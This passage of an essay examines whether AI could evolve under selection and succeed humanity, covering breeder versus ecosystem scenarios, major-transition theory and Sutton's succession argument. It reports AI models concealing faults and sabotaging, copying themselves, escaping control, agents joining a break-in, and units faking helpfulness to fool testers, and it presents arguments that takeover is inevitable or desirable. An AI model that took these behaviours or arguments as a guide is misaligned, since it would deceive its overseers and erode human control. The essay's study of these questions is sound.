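An intelligent AI might work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its faults. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it already had selfish aims, so the objection assumes what it is supposed to explain. This is a good reply to the theory that selection creates selfishness, but unwanted aims could also emerge from training alone, as concealment and sabotage did in the Anthropic experiment on cheating in programming tasks. If a model like that passed its safety tests, developers might base later models on it, and selection would not have removed these traits even though it hadn't produced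 them.

They agree with Hendrycks on one point, that blind selection could make AI systems dangerous if the systems escaped human control and copied themselves, as feral animals breed without people. But escaped systems would not necessarily undergo blind selection, because sufficiently intelligent ones might plan their own successors.

### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences. Viktor Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Luc Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is the biologist who, with Fernando, suggested that patterns replicate in the brain. The paper is about AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution.

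They describe two ways this could happen. In a breeder scenario, people set the standard of success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, AI systems evolve in an open environment that favors whatever spreads best, and people gradually lose control. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

Much of the evidence about ecosystem scenarios comes from digital evolution. In Tierra, Ray's virtual computer, the self-copying programs had no set goal. The original program had 80 instructions, but some of its descendants had only 45 because they had lost the instructions for copying. These parasites ran a neighbour's copying code and took less time to copy because they were shorter. Later, other programs evolved to capture a parasite's processor time when it tried to use their code. Müller and colleagues conclude that selfish replication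 reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

An evolving AI could become harmful well before it matched human intelligence. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no brain but evolved to manipulate the mammals it infects.

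Tierra is good evidence that parasites can evolve without a designer, but its rules made this easy because any program could run its neighbours' code. In one run described in *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata*, by contrast, digital cells with no set objective filled the available space. Few then died, so few new ones formed, and the population settled into stable colonies. An ecosystem needs continuing turnover for selection to keep producing new adaptations.

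Müller and colleagues think AI development is gradually moving towards an ecosystem scenario. One of their examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, uses a language model to modify it, and tests the result. Successful versions can become parents, and because they write code, they may get better at making the next modification. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people chose the programming tests that determine which versions reproduce. By that standard the Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario, even though people no longer choose each parent.

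AI could also evolve much faster than animals, because it can inherit what earlier versions learned and doesn't have to wait for useful mutations. According to the South African site Stuff, Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could work out which abilities it needs to survive and replicate, then find ready-made code that provides them, much as bacteria take up genes.

Their main argument about control is an analogy with antibiotics and pesticides. Suppose a self-copying program has 100 million ordinary copies and 100 copies of a variant that is better at hiding. Each clean-up deletes 99 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the variant copies, and the survivors multiply tenfold before the next clean-up. After four clean-ups, 1,000 ordinary copies and 6,250 variant copies remain. Nearly all the original copies are gone, but most of those left are the variant, which is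 much harder to remove and grows fivefold with every further round. The team therefore says that human control over AI reproduction has to be complete. The argument needs a source of variation, which identical copies lack.

### Selecting for intelligence

Müller and colleagues do not find the history of domestication reassuring. In their view, animal and plant breeders selected for traits that left human control of reproduction intact, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and greater ability may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping. If ability and controllability are linked, selection on one will change the other, just as selecting for longer beetles also lengthened their legs in the earlier example.

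Müller and colleagues' description of breeding is too simple, because breeders have also selected dogs for obedience, which directly affects control. Sheepdogs learn quickly and still do as they are told. But breeders have always been far more intelligent than their dogs, and Müller and colleagues expect AI development to close that gap.

Boudry answers that people have spent decades selecting chess programs for ability, and that the programs now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for dominance has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection. But chess programs are weak evidence for this because they can only choose among legal moves. An agent that has internet access and can write software has many more ways to use its intelligence against the people in charge.

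### The exchange in PNAS

In a letter published in PNAS in July 2026, a shortened version of his arguments, Boudry argued that current AI is domesticated and that the danger is further off than Müller and colleagues suppose. They had objected that when companies publish their models' weights, hobbyists, rivals and criminals can all copy and modify them, which looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Boudry replies in his longer essay that this is still breeding, just as it was when thousands of farmers and dog owners bred animals without a central plan. He adds that because breeders want different things, they are less likely to end up with one selfish type.

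Breeders with different tastes can still select for the same trait if they work in the same way. Early farmers gathered the grain that stayed on the stalk and sowed some of it the next year, so cereals lost the ability to scatter their own seeds without the farmers needing to plan it. Many AI users might similarly keep whichever assistant they find hardest to give up. But this kind of unplanned selection does not always weaken human control, since the cereals became more dependent on people.

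Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, through an accident or a malicious release. He predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But parasites need hosts to survive, and an AI that could maintain its own computers and power supply would not depend on people in this way.

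In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal to the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty about a grave threat is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against it. They also argue that breeding can go wrong, because testers of complex AI see only how a system behaves and may miss rare disasters. For example, if a model fails badly once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the failure, but 100 million uses a day would produce about 100 failures. They cite reports that some AI models have already copied themselves without explicit instructions. They say this copying is not yet a consequence of evolution but could allow a shift to the ecosystem scenario.

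Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that the precautionary principle ignores what people lose by doing without a technology, as when opposition to nuclear power led to deaths from air pollution. He allows that irreversible catastrophes may deserve special treatment. He also says, about testing, that breeders chose dogs by appearance and behaviour for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true, but a badly bred dog can harm only the people near it, while a company can run the same faulty model in millions of conversations at once.

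Boudry also denies that today's language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's misleading wing pattern helps the moth's genes spread, but a model's false answer, he argues, doesn't affect whether the model is copied in future. This argument may not hold over several releases. If flattering or misleading answers help a model keep its users, and the developer builds the next model from the same weights or the users' ratings, the tendency to give such answers could spread. Boudry thinks selection currently works against deception, because companies retrain models that appear to deceive.

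Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want regulators to be able to tell when a breeder scenario is becoming an ecosystem. They propose checking whether an AI system can copy itself, pass changes on to its copies, produce variations, and act on the outside world through tools such as a web browser, and whether some pressure favours certain variants. Developers would keep records of each system's ancestry, much as breeders keep pedigrees. Developers would also have to prevent systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised, and test that shutdown works.

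Most of these are rules rather than measurements. Epidemiologists measure the average number of new infections that each case causes, which would provide a real threshold. Suppose an unauthorised AI copy makes 0.2 further copies a day. If defenders take four days on average to find and delete it, each copy leaves 0.8 successors and the outbreak dies out, but if they take six days, each leaves 1.2 and the outbreak grows.

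### A model of human and AI coevolution

Butler thought machines would depend on people and therefore treat them kindly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (November 2026), Lo and Zhao test this idea with a mathematical model. Each unit in the model is a fixed amount of computing power that runs AI, and a lineage is a group of units that share weights and infrastructure. In every generation, a share f of a lineage's units provides a service to people, and the rest use all their resources to make more copies. Later generations inherit f.

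In a normal generation, a unit that helps people leaves fewer copies by a fraction c. But with probability p, a failure such as a fault in the shared weights hits the whole lineage at once, and units continue only if somebody restores them. Suppose people restore only units that have been helpful and give no other reward. Let H be the number of copies that people restore per helpful unit, and A the number that the lineage can restore by itself. The value of f that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is then

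f = p/c − (1 − p) × A/H,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any above 1 as 1.

If failures come once in 20 generations, helping reduces a unit's copies by 10 per cent and AI cannot restore itself, f is 0.05/0.10 = 0.5. A lineage that never helped would disappear at the first failure, while one in which every unit helped would survive but grow more slowly. If a unit that does not help leaves two copies in a normal generation and H is 1, the fully helpful lineage grows 1.8-fold in normal generations and keeps its size in a failure. The half-helpful lineage grows 1.9-fold in normal generations and loses half its units in a failure. After 19 normal generations and one failure, the half-helpful lineage is about 40 per cent larger than the fully helpful one.

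Helpfulness declines as AI becomes better at restoring itself. In this example, f falls to 0.31 when A is a fifth of H, and to zero when A is about 53 per cent of H. Helpfulness also depends on which units people restore. If they restore units regardless of behaviour, helpful lineages lose something by helping while their rivals get the same benefit, and selection removes the helpful ones. Butler's argument therefore omits the condition that people must direct their support to the machines that treat them well. When A is zero in the example, people must restore helpful units more than about 74 per cent of the time and selfish ones less than 26 per cent.

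Lo and Zhao find that selection among humans can remove checking too, because it burdens the people who do it while others may share the benefit. A growing AI population can also spread limited human help too thinly. Even where selection favours some helpfulness, there may be too little to stop the human population from shrinking. In 52 per cent of 1,000 simulated histories that differed only in the timing of failures, AI became helpful enough to secure lasting human growth within ten human generations. In the model, an AI population that cannot restore itself never drives people to extinction, because its numbers fall when the human population does.

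The value of a mixed lineage depends on its units acting independently, but copies with the same weights may well act alike. If all units in a lineage did the same thing in any one generation, selection would favour either always helping or never helping. With the figures above, always helping would win only while A was below about 16 per cent of H, instead of 53 per cent. Lo and Zhao regard their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because the quantities involved are hard to estimate.

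Their model also improves on the claim that imperfect control selects for escape. Suppose a unit loses 10 per cent of its copies by being genuinely helpful, 15 per cent by faking helpfulness and 20 per cent by escaping control. Testers misjudge one in ten genuinely helpful or openly selfish units and never catch fakers. If the penalty for being judged selfish is 10 per cent of a unit's copies, openly selfish units win. At 30 per cent, helpful units win. At 90 per cent, fakers win, because helpful units are sometimes penalised by mistake. If testers misjudged only one helpful or openly selfish unit in a hundred, helpful units would win under any penalty above about 10 per cent. On these assumptions, imperfect human control can still favour helpful units, but accurate testing matters more than harsh punishment.

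### Evidence that would settle the disagreement

Hendrycks, Boudry and the *Evolvable AI* team all think blind selection among self-copying AI systems would be dangerous. They disagree about how firmly people control the copying and whether selecting for ability weakens that control.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* holds that computers cannot succeed humans unless they replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. The clearest sign of an ecosystem scenario would be unauthorised copies that kept spreading and inherited differences that affected how well they spread. If such copies kept appearing but always died out, that would support Boudry's view. Hendrycks's worry requires a different test, because people could go on approving every copy while competition left them little choice. Researchers could check whether a developer withdraws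 a popular model that turns out to be unsafe, even if customers would move to a rival.

The link between ability and controllability is harder to observe in ordinary products because developers change many things at once. Lo and Zhao cite the July 2026 test in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The test shows that capable agents can get out of control, but not that their ability was the cause, since their training and the test's safeguards also mattered.

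A selection experiment could separate these causes. Over several rounds, researchers would make many variants of a model, keep those that scored best on cognitive tests, and make new variants from them. In a comparison line, they would choose the survivors at random. If the first line became worse at accepting correction or shutdown than the second, then selecting for ability would reduce controllability, as Müller and colleagues fear, at least for that kind of model. The researchers could then select a third line for both ability and controllability. If both improved, developers could breed AI as people bred sheepdogs. If each gain in ability still reduced controllability, people could lose control even though they chose which variants to breed from.

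## Would AI count as a major transition?

Moravec, Tegmark and Sutton each chose their own stages for the history of life, and someone with other interests could choose differently. The biochemist Nick Lane's ten great inventions of evolution, for example, include sight, warm blood and death. Biologists have a more carefully defined notion of a stage, the major transition, which John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry set out in a 1995 book, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. *Early evolution without a tree of life* gives their list of eight:

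1. Replicating molecules came together in compartments.
2. Genes that had replicated separately joined into chromosomes.
3. DNA and proteins took over from RNA, a related molecule that had done both their jobs.
4. Simple cells like bacteria gave rise to eukaryotic cells, which have a nucleus.
5. Asexual populations became sexual.
6. Single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones.
7. Solitary animals formed colonies.
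8. Primate societies became human societies, with language.

### Two criteria

Maynard Smith and Szathmáry mainly looked for changes in how living things store information and pass it on. In an interview for Web of Stories, Maynard Smith gave the example of sex, through which offspring get their genetic information from two parents instead of one. The two biologists also noticed that after many of these changes, things that had reproduced independently could reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes both criteria and points out that language does not meet the second.

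| Event | New way of passing on information? | New individual that reproduces as a whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Chromosomes | Yes: linked genes pass on together | Yes: genes no longer replicate separately |
| Eukaryotic cell | Partly: one cell now contains two partners' genes | Yes: two microbes became one cell |
| Multicellular bodies | Partly: cells also pass on which genes are switched on | Yes: most cells reproduce only within the body |
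| Genetic code | Yes: genes can specify proteins | Disputed |
| Language | Yes: people can pass on almost any idea | Disputed |

Chromosomes meet both criteria, and a simple case suggests why they spread. Suppose a primitive cell needs five genes and has four loose copies of each when it divides. If each copy goes at random to one of the two daughters, a given daughter lacks at least one gene about 28 per cent of the time. If the genes are instead joined into four identical chromosomes, a given daughter lacks genes only when all four chromosomes go to the other daughter, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, adds that joining genes also reduces competition between them, a benefit that can outweigh the extra time needed to copy a long chromosome.

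Szathmáry's 2015 revision has seven transitions and keeps both criteria, which he calls "a feature rather than a bug". A new kind of individual often needs a new kind of inheritance. In a body with specialised cells, for instance, a liver cell has to pass on its pattern of active genes as well as its DNA. The philosopher Samir Okasha discusses Szathmáry's reasons in a 2022 review, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, which has the same title as the 1995 book.

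Okasha would still drop the information criterion, which would remove the genetic code, sex and language from the list of transitions. He thinks it is unclear what counts as a change in the way information passes on, and that a single theory is more likely to explain the events that remain. The biologist Matthew Herron would also exclude the genetic code and language, but add neglected cases in which new individuals did form.

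On this narrower definition, AI could not count as a major transition, however capable it became, unless it led to a new kind of individual. The broader definition is more favourable to successor accounts because it lets them include brains, which were not on the original list. Jablonka and Lamb (2005), in *Evolution of information in major transitions*, credit nervous systems with making social and cultural heredity possible, because animals could pass on what they had learned.

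AI may meet the information criterion too. Szathmáry distinguishes limited heredity, which can pass on only a few types, from unlimited heredity, in which the possible types vastly outnumber the individuals. A file of weights has unlimited heredity, but so does a book, and computers copied files exactly long before they ran large neural networks. AI adds the direct copying of learned skills, which Sutton counts among the main advantages of digital minds. It is hard to say whether this change is on the scale of language or of printing, which illustrates Okasha's objection to the criterion.

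### What a joint individual would need

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey asks whether people and AI could together become a new individual. He applies Lewontin's conditions to pairs made up of a person and an AI device. The pairs would have to differ, their differences would have to affect how many new pairs they produced, and the new pairs would have to resemble the pairs that produced them.

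Biologists distinguish fraternal transitions, in which relatives such as the cells of a body stay together, from egalitarian ones, in which different kinds of partners join. A union of people and AI would be egalitarian. The main difficulty in such transitions is heredity, because partners that reproduce separately can easily end up in different combinations in the next generation.

Rainey's solution is ecological scaffolding, in which outside conditions can keep the partners together at first. He imagines a pond in which bacteria can reach the oxygen at the surface only by clinging to reeds. One cell settles on each reed and grows into a mat, which eventually becomes too heavy and sinks. Cells from a surviving mat then colonise the empty reed. The mats now have offspring, even though the bacteria have not evolved to live in groups. Cells that grow slowly but make more glue may outcompete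 others in the long run, because their mats last longer and colonise more reeds.

He also reports an experiment in which red and green bacteria shared the 60 wells of a plate in equal numbers. Every 48 hours the experimenters picked the 30 communities closest to an even mix, moved two samples of about 100 cells from each to fresh wells, and discarded the rest. Green cells grow faster, and when the experimenters picked communities at random instead, green had taken over all of them after 35 rounds. When they picked by colour, the mixed communities lasted. Selection on communities can therefore overcome selection within them, at least while experimenters impose it. Rainey expects the bacteria eventually to evolve their own ways of keeping the mix even, and mathematical models support him, but the experiment did not reach that stage.

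For people, the scaffold could be a law requiring everyone to have an AI device and parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Nothing would need to enter human DNA. Rainey thinks such inheritance already happens in a small way when a child gets a parent's old phone with the apps still on it. He suggests that children should inherit from only one parent, as they do with mitochondria, to avoid conflict between two inherited versions. He worries that governments or religious groups could alter what is passed down.

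Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable". A law could create the conditions within a few years, but natural selection would then work at the speed of human generations. Suppose 1 per cent of families have a type of device that helps them raise 5 per cent more surviving children than other families. Even if every child inherits the parent's type, that type would take about 94 generations, or some 2,350 years, to spread to half of all families.

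Software updates would slow this down further. If each year's update preserves 90 per cent of what makes one family's device different from another's, only about 7 per cent is left after 25 years. The slope that measures heritability would then be about 0.07, compared with 0.5 for the apprentices in the earlier arrow-making example.

Rainey considers the objection that hammers also affect people's lives and pass from parent to child. He replies that a hammer barely responds to its user, whereas an AI device can learn from a person and prompt action immediately, so dependence could grow much faster. His reply is a good reason to expect dependence on AI, but it does not explain why a child would inherit a parent's particular version.

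### Dependence and reproduction

A 2025 opinion piece in PNAS by Rainey and Michael Hochberg, of the University of Montpellier, puts more weight on dependence. Its opening, which Bownds (2025) reprints in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, describes a hypothetical AI system embedded in institutions around the world. The system does not replicate, but it learns from people and influences them in return. Rainey and Hochberg argue that as people and AI came to rely on each other, selection could begin to act on the two together.

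*Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes early signs of such a transition. AI already influences people's choice of partner and access to education, people train AI systems that then affect their behaviour, and doing without AI may become harder. In one possible future the paper describes, people would provide reproduction and energy while AI handled information.

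These signs fall well short of what a new individual requires. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, West, Fisher and colleagues (2015) set two conditions: the parts can reproduce only within the larger unit, and they have so little conflict that the unit behaves like a single organism. *Melipona* bees meet the first condition but not the second, because their colonies have too much conflict. Human societies meet neither, and people who rely on phones to find their way can still have children without them.

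If there were a single worldwide AI system, selection would also have nothing to act on, because there would be only one combination of humanity and AI. Bownds's summary of the argument suggests that cultures with different AI systems could compete with one another, which would avoid this problem. But Rainey had denied in his 2023 paper that societies leave offspring as beehives do. He compared one society spreading at another's expense to grey squirrels replacing red ones in parts of Britain.

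Other researchers think people already belong to larger individuals. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that a closed human group and its culture form a unit called a sociont, and that socionts emerged more than half a million years ago. If so, AI might become a new part of an existing individual.

### Parts that begin as products

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but AI began as something people made. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Comptes Rendus Biologies, 2026), Rainey considers whether a lineage could produce a new part itself and then reproduce together with it, which he calls an autogenic transition.

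Most things a lineage produces do not lead to a new individual. A duplicated gene, for example, remains part of the same organism. Occasionally a product becomes independent, as did the cells of a dog tumour that spread from one animal to another and have evolved as a separate lineage. Experiments with microbes suggest that a product can also take on a role in reproduction, since mutant cells that began by exploiting a group became the cells that founded new groups, much like eggs or sperm.

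Rainey describes three routes for AI. In the first, AI systems persist and improve without having offspring, as he thinks today's language models do. They can change which people do well, but he acknowledges that the human–AI combination does not reproduce, which is an important limit on the 2025 argument. In the second, AI systems reproduce by themselves and form partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI systems from their parents, as in his 2023 proposal. He considers this the clearest candidate for an autogenic transition.

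The partner that starts such a transition might not remain in charge. In the eukaryotic cell, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, while the other lost most of its genes and became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's position, essential but subordinate. Hochberg is less worried. He says in the institute's 2025 press release that many transitions involved a loss of autonomy but led to more stable forms of organisation, though that stability would not reassure anyone who values autonomy for its own sake.

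### Five cases

One question separates a new individual from a useful partnership: does the whole have offspring that resemble it?

A cell with mitochondria reproduces as a unit. When it divides, each daughter cell receives some of its mitochondria, and neither the mitochondria nor the rest of the cell can normally reproduce without the other.

A beaver and its dam do not reproduce as a unit. Young beavers that move away build dams like their parents' because they have similar genes and live on similar streams. If a flood bent the old dam, the new dams will not have the bend. A beaver that takes over its parents' dam has the same dam, not a descendant of it.

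Farmers and their cattle come closer to forming a new individual. A daughter may take over part of her parents' land along with calves from their herd, so the new farm resembles the old one. Dairy farming has even changed human genes, so more adults can digest milk in populations that have long kept dairy animals. But the family and the herd can separate, since the farmer's children can become teachers and another family can buy the cows. West and colleagues do count leaf-cutter ants and the fungus they grow for food as a new individual. A young queen takes a piece of her mother's fungus with her when she leaves to found a nest, and neither partner can do without the other.

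A person with an AI assistant currently has less of a shared inheritance than the farmer. A company provides the same weights to millions of customers, so their assistants differ mainly in settings and stored conversations. Children usually start with a new account and can switch companies at any time. The pair would begin to qualify if children inherited their parents' assistants with the history intact, kept them, and had more or fewer children depending on which assistant they inherited.

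A fully automated AI laboratory would produce new models, but models are only part of a laboratory. To reproduce as a whole, it would need to set up another laboratory with its own chips and power supply, using copies of its weights and working methods. A laboratory that only kept improving its own models would follow Rainey's first route.

Rainey also considers companies that still employ people. If an AI system stored a company's routines and knowledge, it could be copied to a new site and recruit staff there, and the new organisation would resemble its parent. He credits some of this thinking to Thore Schönfeldt of the University of Vienna, who asks in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* how people and replicating AI lineages could undergo such a transition.

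Fast-food chains already do something similar without AI, since they copy routines to new branches and hire people to follow them. But head office usually writes the manual, so a change in one branch reaches later branches only if head office adopts it. For organisations to evolve as Rainey describes, each would have to found others from its own version of the system.

### Replacement, merger or a new channel

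A laboratory that reproduced without people would be a new individual, but people would not be part of it. Successor accounts often do not distinguish this outcome, replacement, from two others. In a replacement, AI continues and humanity disappears or no longer matters. In a merger, people and AI reproduce as a single unit. In the third, people reproduce as before and AI becomes a new channel of information within human culture, as writing did.

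Moravec and Sutton expect machines to replace people, as Butler did in 1863, although Butler's later idea of machines as human limbs is closer to a merger. Tegmark's Life 3.0 could be a replacement or a merger, because it could consist of machines or of people who redesign their bodies. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also predict a major transition, but the evolving AI systems they fear might live off people as parasites do, which would not be a merger and might not be a replacement. Blackmore's third replicator is a new channel, but it would operate without people and so outside human culture as it now exists.

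The theory of major transitions gives little support to the idea that AI would replace earlier forms of life. *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* stresses that the word "transition" does not mean that complex organisms replace simpler ones. Bacteria still live alongside eukaryotic cells, and single-celled organisms alongside animals. Moravec modelled his forecast on a hypothetical takeover from clay genes, which is not on Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's list of major transitions. Okasha doubts that life has an inherent tendency towards further transitions. Multicellular life evolved at least 16 times, yet the great majority of bacterial and similar lineages never made any such transition.

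Rainey and Hochberg describe a merger of people and AI, as does Agüera y Arcas when he extends his theory of symbiosis to them. But symbiosis, a close association between different organisms, is common and rarely produces a new individual. West and colleagues say that major transitions do not include the partnerships between squid and the glowing bacteria that camouflage them, or between people and their gut microbes, because the partners do not depend on each other enough and still have conflicting interests. The microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell could reproduce on their own before they joined, whereas AI systems generally depend on people to copy them. For the comparison to hold, AI would have to begin reproducing independently, or families or organisations would have to pass it on as part of themselves.

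A person and an AI system can cooperate closely in thinking without merging in this sense. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026), which Hochberg co-wrote, describes a "humanbot" in which the two are tightly coupled but remain distinct agents. Shi makes the converse point in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (2026) that a human–AI pair could evolve as one individual and still need further organisation to think as one.

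So far, AI is best described as a new channel within human culture. This matches Rainey's first route, where he places today's language models. Researchers could test whether people and AI were beginning to merge by surveying families and comparing children's AI assistants with those of their parents and classmates. If the children's assistants were consistently more like their parents' than their classmates', because families handed them down, and if the inherited differences affected how many children people had, selection would have started to act on people and AI together.

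## Does it follow that AI will or should replace people?

Many successor accounts conclude that machines will take over from people and that people should welcome it. Either conclusion could be true without the other. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an employee of a large AI company who thought nobody could now stop superintelligence (intelligence far beyond any person's). He saw no alternative to AI ruling humanity permanently, yet called this "not my preferred outcome". Someone else might want machines to take over but doubt that they will.

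### Sutton's four steps

Sutton set out his argument that succession is inevitable in his interview with Patel:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

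He concludes that power will pass "to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans". Including augmented humans makes the conclusion more likely to be true but changes its meaning, since people with improved minds might still be people. Torres (2026) points out in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that many who want our biological species to be replaced reject AI successionism, because they want the successors to be transformed humans.

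An outcome is inevitable only if every step towards it is nearly certain. If each of Sutton's four steps had a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all four holding would be about 66 per cent.

### Whether humanity can hold back

Events in late 2026 tested the claim that nobody can decide for humanity. On 12 September the four biggest AI companies, which rarely agree, endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic went further in November by postponing pretraining of its next model until at least January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would extend it if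 security work fell behind. OpenAI's leaders replied within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. The article's Chinese edition reports that OpenAI would rather give up superintelligence than build it at the expense of human control.

So fierce competitors can agree to hold back, and one of them has given up at least six weeks. Other details support Sutton's view. Anthropic carried on with smaller research projects during its pause. Amodei thinks only a law could make every company comply, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, doesn't think the industry needs to slow down. An agreement between rivals to slow down may also break cartel law, so OpenAI asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) says the agreement is harder to put into practice. When the companies that had signed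 an accord with the White House met officials in December, they set dates for hiring outside auditors and introducing internal controls. The milestones in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* cover monitoring but don't limit the pace of development.

Restraint also requires less unity than Sutton's premise implies. In 1987, governments that agreed on little else agreed to cut production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They didn't need a shared view of how to run the world, though it helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. Only a few companies can currently train the most capable AI models, but they have no equally profitable substitute.

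Sutton can answer that restraint has to last, because superintelligence needs to be developed only once. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that somebody able to build it does so, restraint has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 50 years. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance is 95 per cent. A pause of a few weeks is therefore weak evidence of what will happen eventually, although it may affect what safeguards exist by then.

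The lack of a central authority is also hard to treat as a fixed fact, because Sutton campaigns to keep it that way. In 2025 he told an audience in Singapore to "resist the calls for centralised control", NUS reported. Later that year he described the wish to control AI as an attempt to grasp "a control that we have never really had", according to BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025). If people would gain control by ignoring his advice, the outcome depends partly on what they choose.

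### Understanding intelligence and going beyond it

Sutton expects the explanation of intelligence to be short. In a lecture at MIT in May 2026, he said the core design of an AI might take about five pages of code, as The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports. His proposal, OaK (options and knowledge), is an agent that sets itself small problems, learns ways to solve them, and uses the results to build a model of its world. He acknowledged that he cannot yet show it working on a large scale, because networks that keep learning tend to forget what they learned earlier or lose the ability to learn new things. He said researchers have needed a reliable solution for 40 years. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he puts the chance of something resembling AGI at one in four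 by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

AI could take over without anyone reaching this understanding, but Sutton's age of design depends on it. Failing to reach it would therefore weaken his case for welcoming AI successors more than his case for expecting them.

Once an AI matched people, its developers would have obvious reasons to keep improving it, as the developers of chess programs did. The 2026 proposals are meant to intervene at this point. Amodei suggests that companies wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve later ones. That would slow AI's self-improvement but not stop it, since a 90-day wait still allows four generations a year.

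OpenAI's proposed limit would rise as safety methods improved, and companies would have to demonstrate safeguards before moving up a level. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparison hard. Predicting text is also a different skill from planning or persuading, so a model might stay under the limit and still be too clever to control.

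### Whether intelligence brings power

People have far more power than chimpanzees, in large part because they are more intelligent. Among people, power depends much less on intelligence, because it also comes from money, office, numbers and allies. Sutton could reasonably say that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee than the gap between two people.

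Even so, gaining power is different from replacing everyone else. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion article in Scientific American, notes that some bacteria even gained from the arrival of animals, by living inside them. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Agüera y Arcas said at a conference that year that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That is hard to accept for species, since people wiped out the moa, New Zealand's giant flightless birds, within about two centuries of arriving, as a side effect of hunting them for food.

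The Scientific American article also explains how competition could displace people without hostility. It describes two nations run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One looks after its people lavishly, while the other spends more on acquiring resources and eventually overpowers it. How quickly this happens depends on the cost of looking after people. If the nations start equal, and the thrifty one grows by 5 per cent a year and the generous one by 4.5, the thrifty nation is about 60 per cent larger after a century and 11 times as large after five. An agreement to support their people could remove the disadvantage, but this again requires the coordination that Sutton thinks is missing.

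His own ideal is hard to reconcile with this step. He told BTA that he would like society to resemble a coral reef or a jungle, where many forces compete and none completely dominates, because he thinks dystopia follows whenever one does. If the most intelligent things always gain power, such a balance could last only among AI systems of similar ability, and people would be the weakest party in it.

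### Estep's account of gradual delegation

Estep describes a route to succession that doesn't require AI to seek power. AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that an AI with almost any fixed goal would have reason to protect itself, improve itself and acquire resources. Estep replies that today's language models have no fixed goal and serve whatever goals users bring, holding them "as a river contains water". But the companies that run these models already do most of what Omohundro and Bostrom feared an AI would do for itself. They guard the weights against theft, try to stop rivals from copying the model, raise money for chips and electricity, and make each version more capable.

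As AI improves, people delegate more of this work to it, until it makes the decisions they used to make. Estep calls this instrumental succession, because people hand over control as a by-product of pursuing other aims. He compares it to a car with controls for both a person and a computer. The computer learns from everything the driver does and gradually takes over until the driver's controls no longer work. His main evidence is that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Engineers now mostly direct and review, and he expects meaningful oversight to become difficult once they can't follow what they are reviewing.

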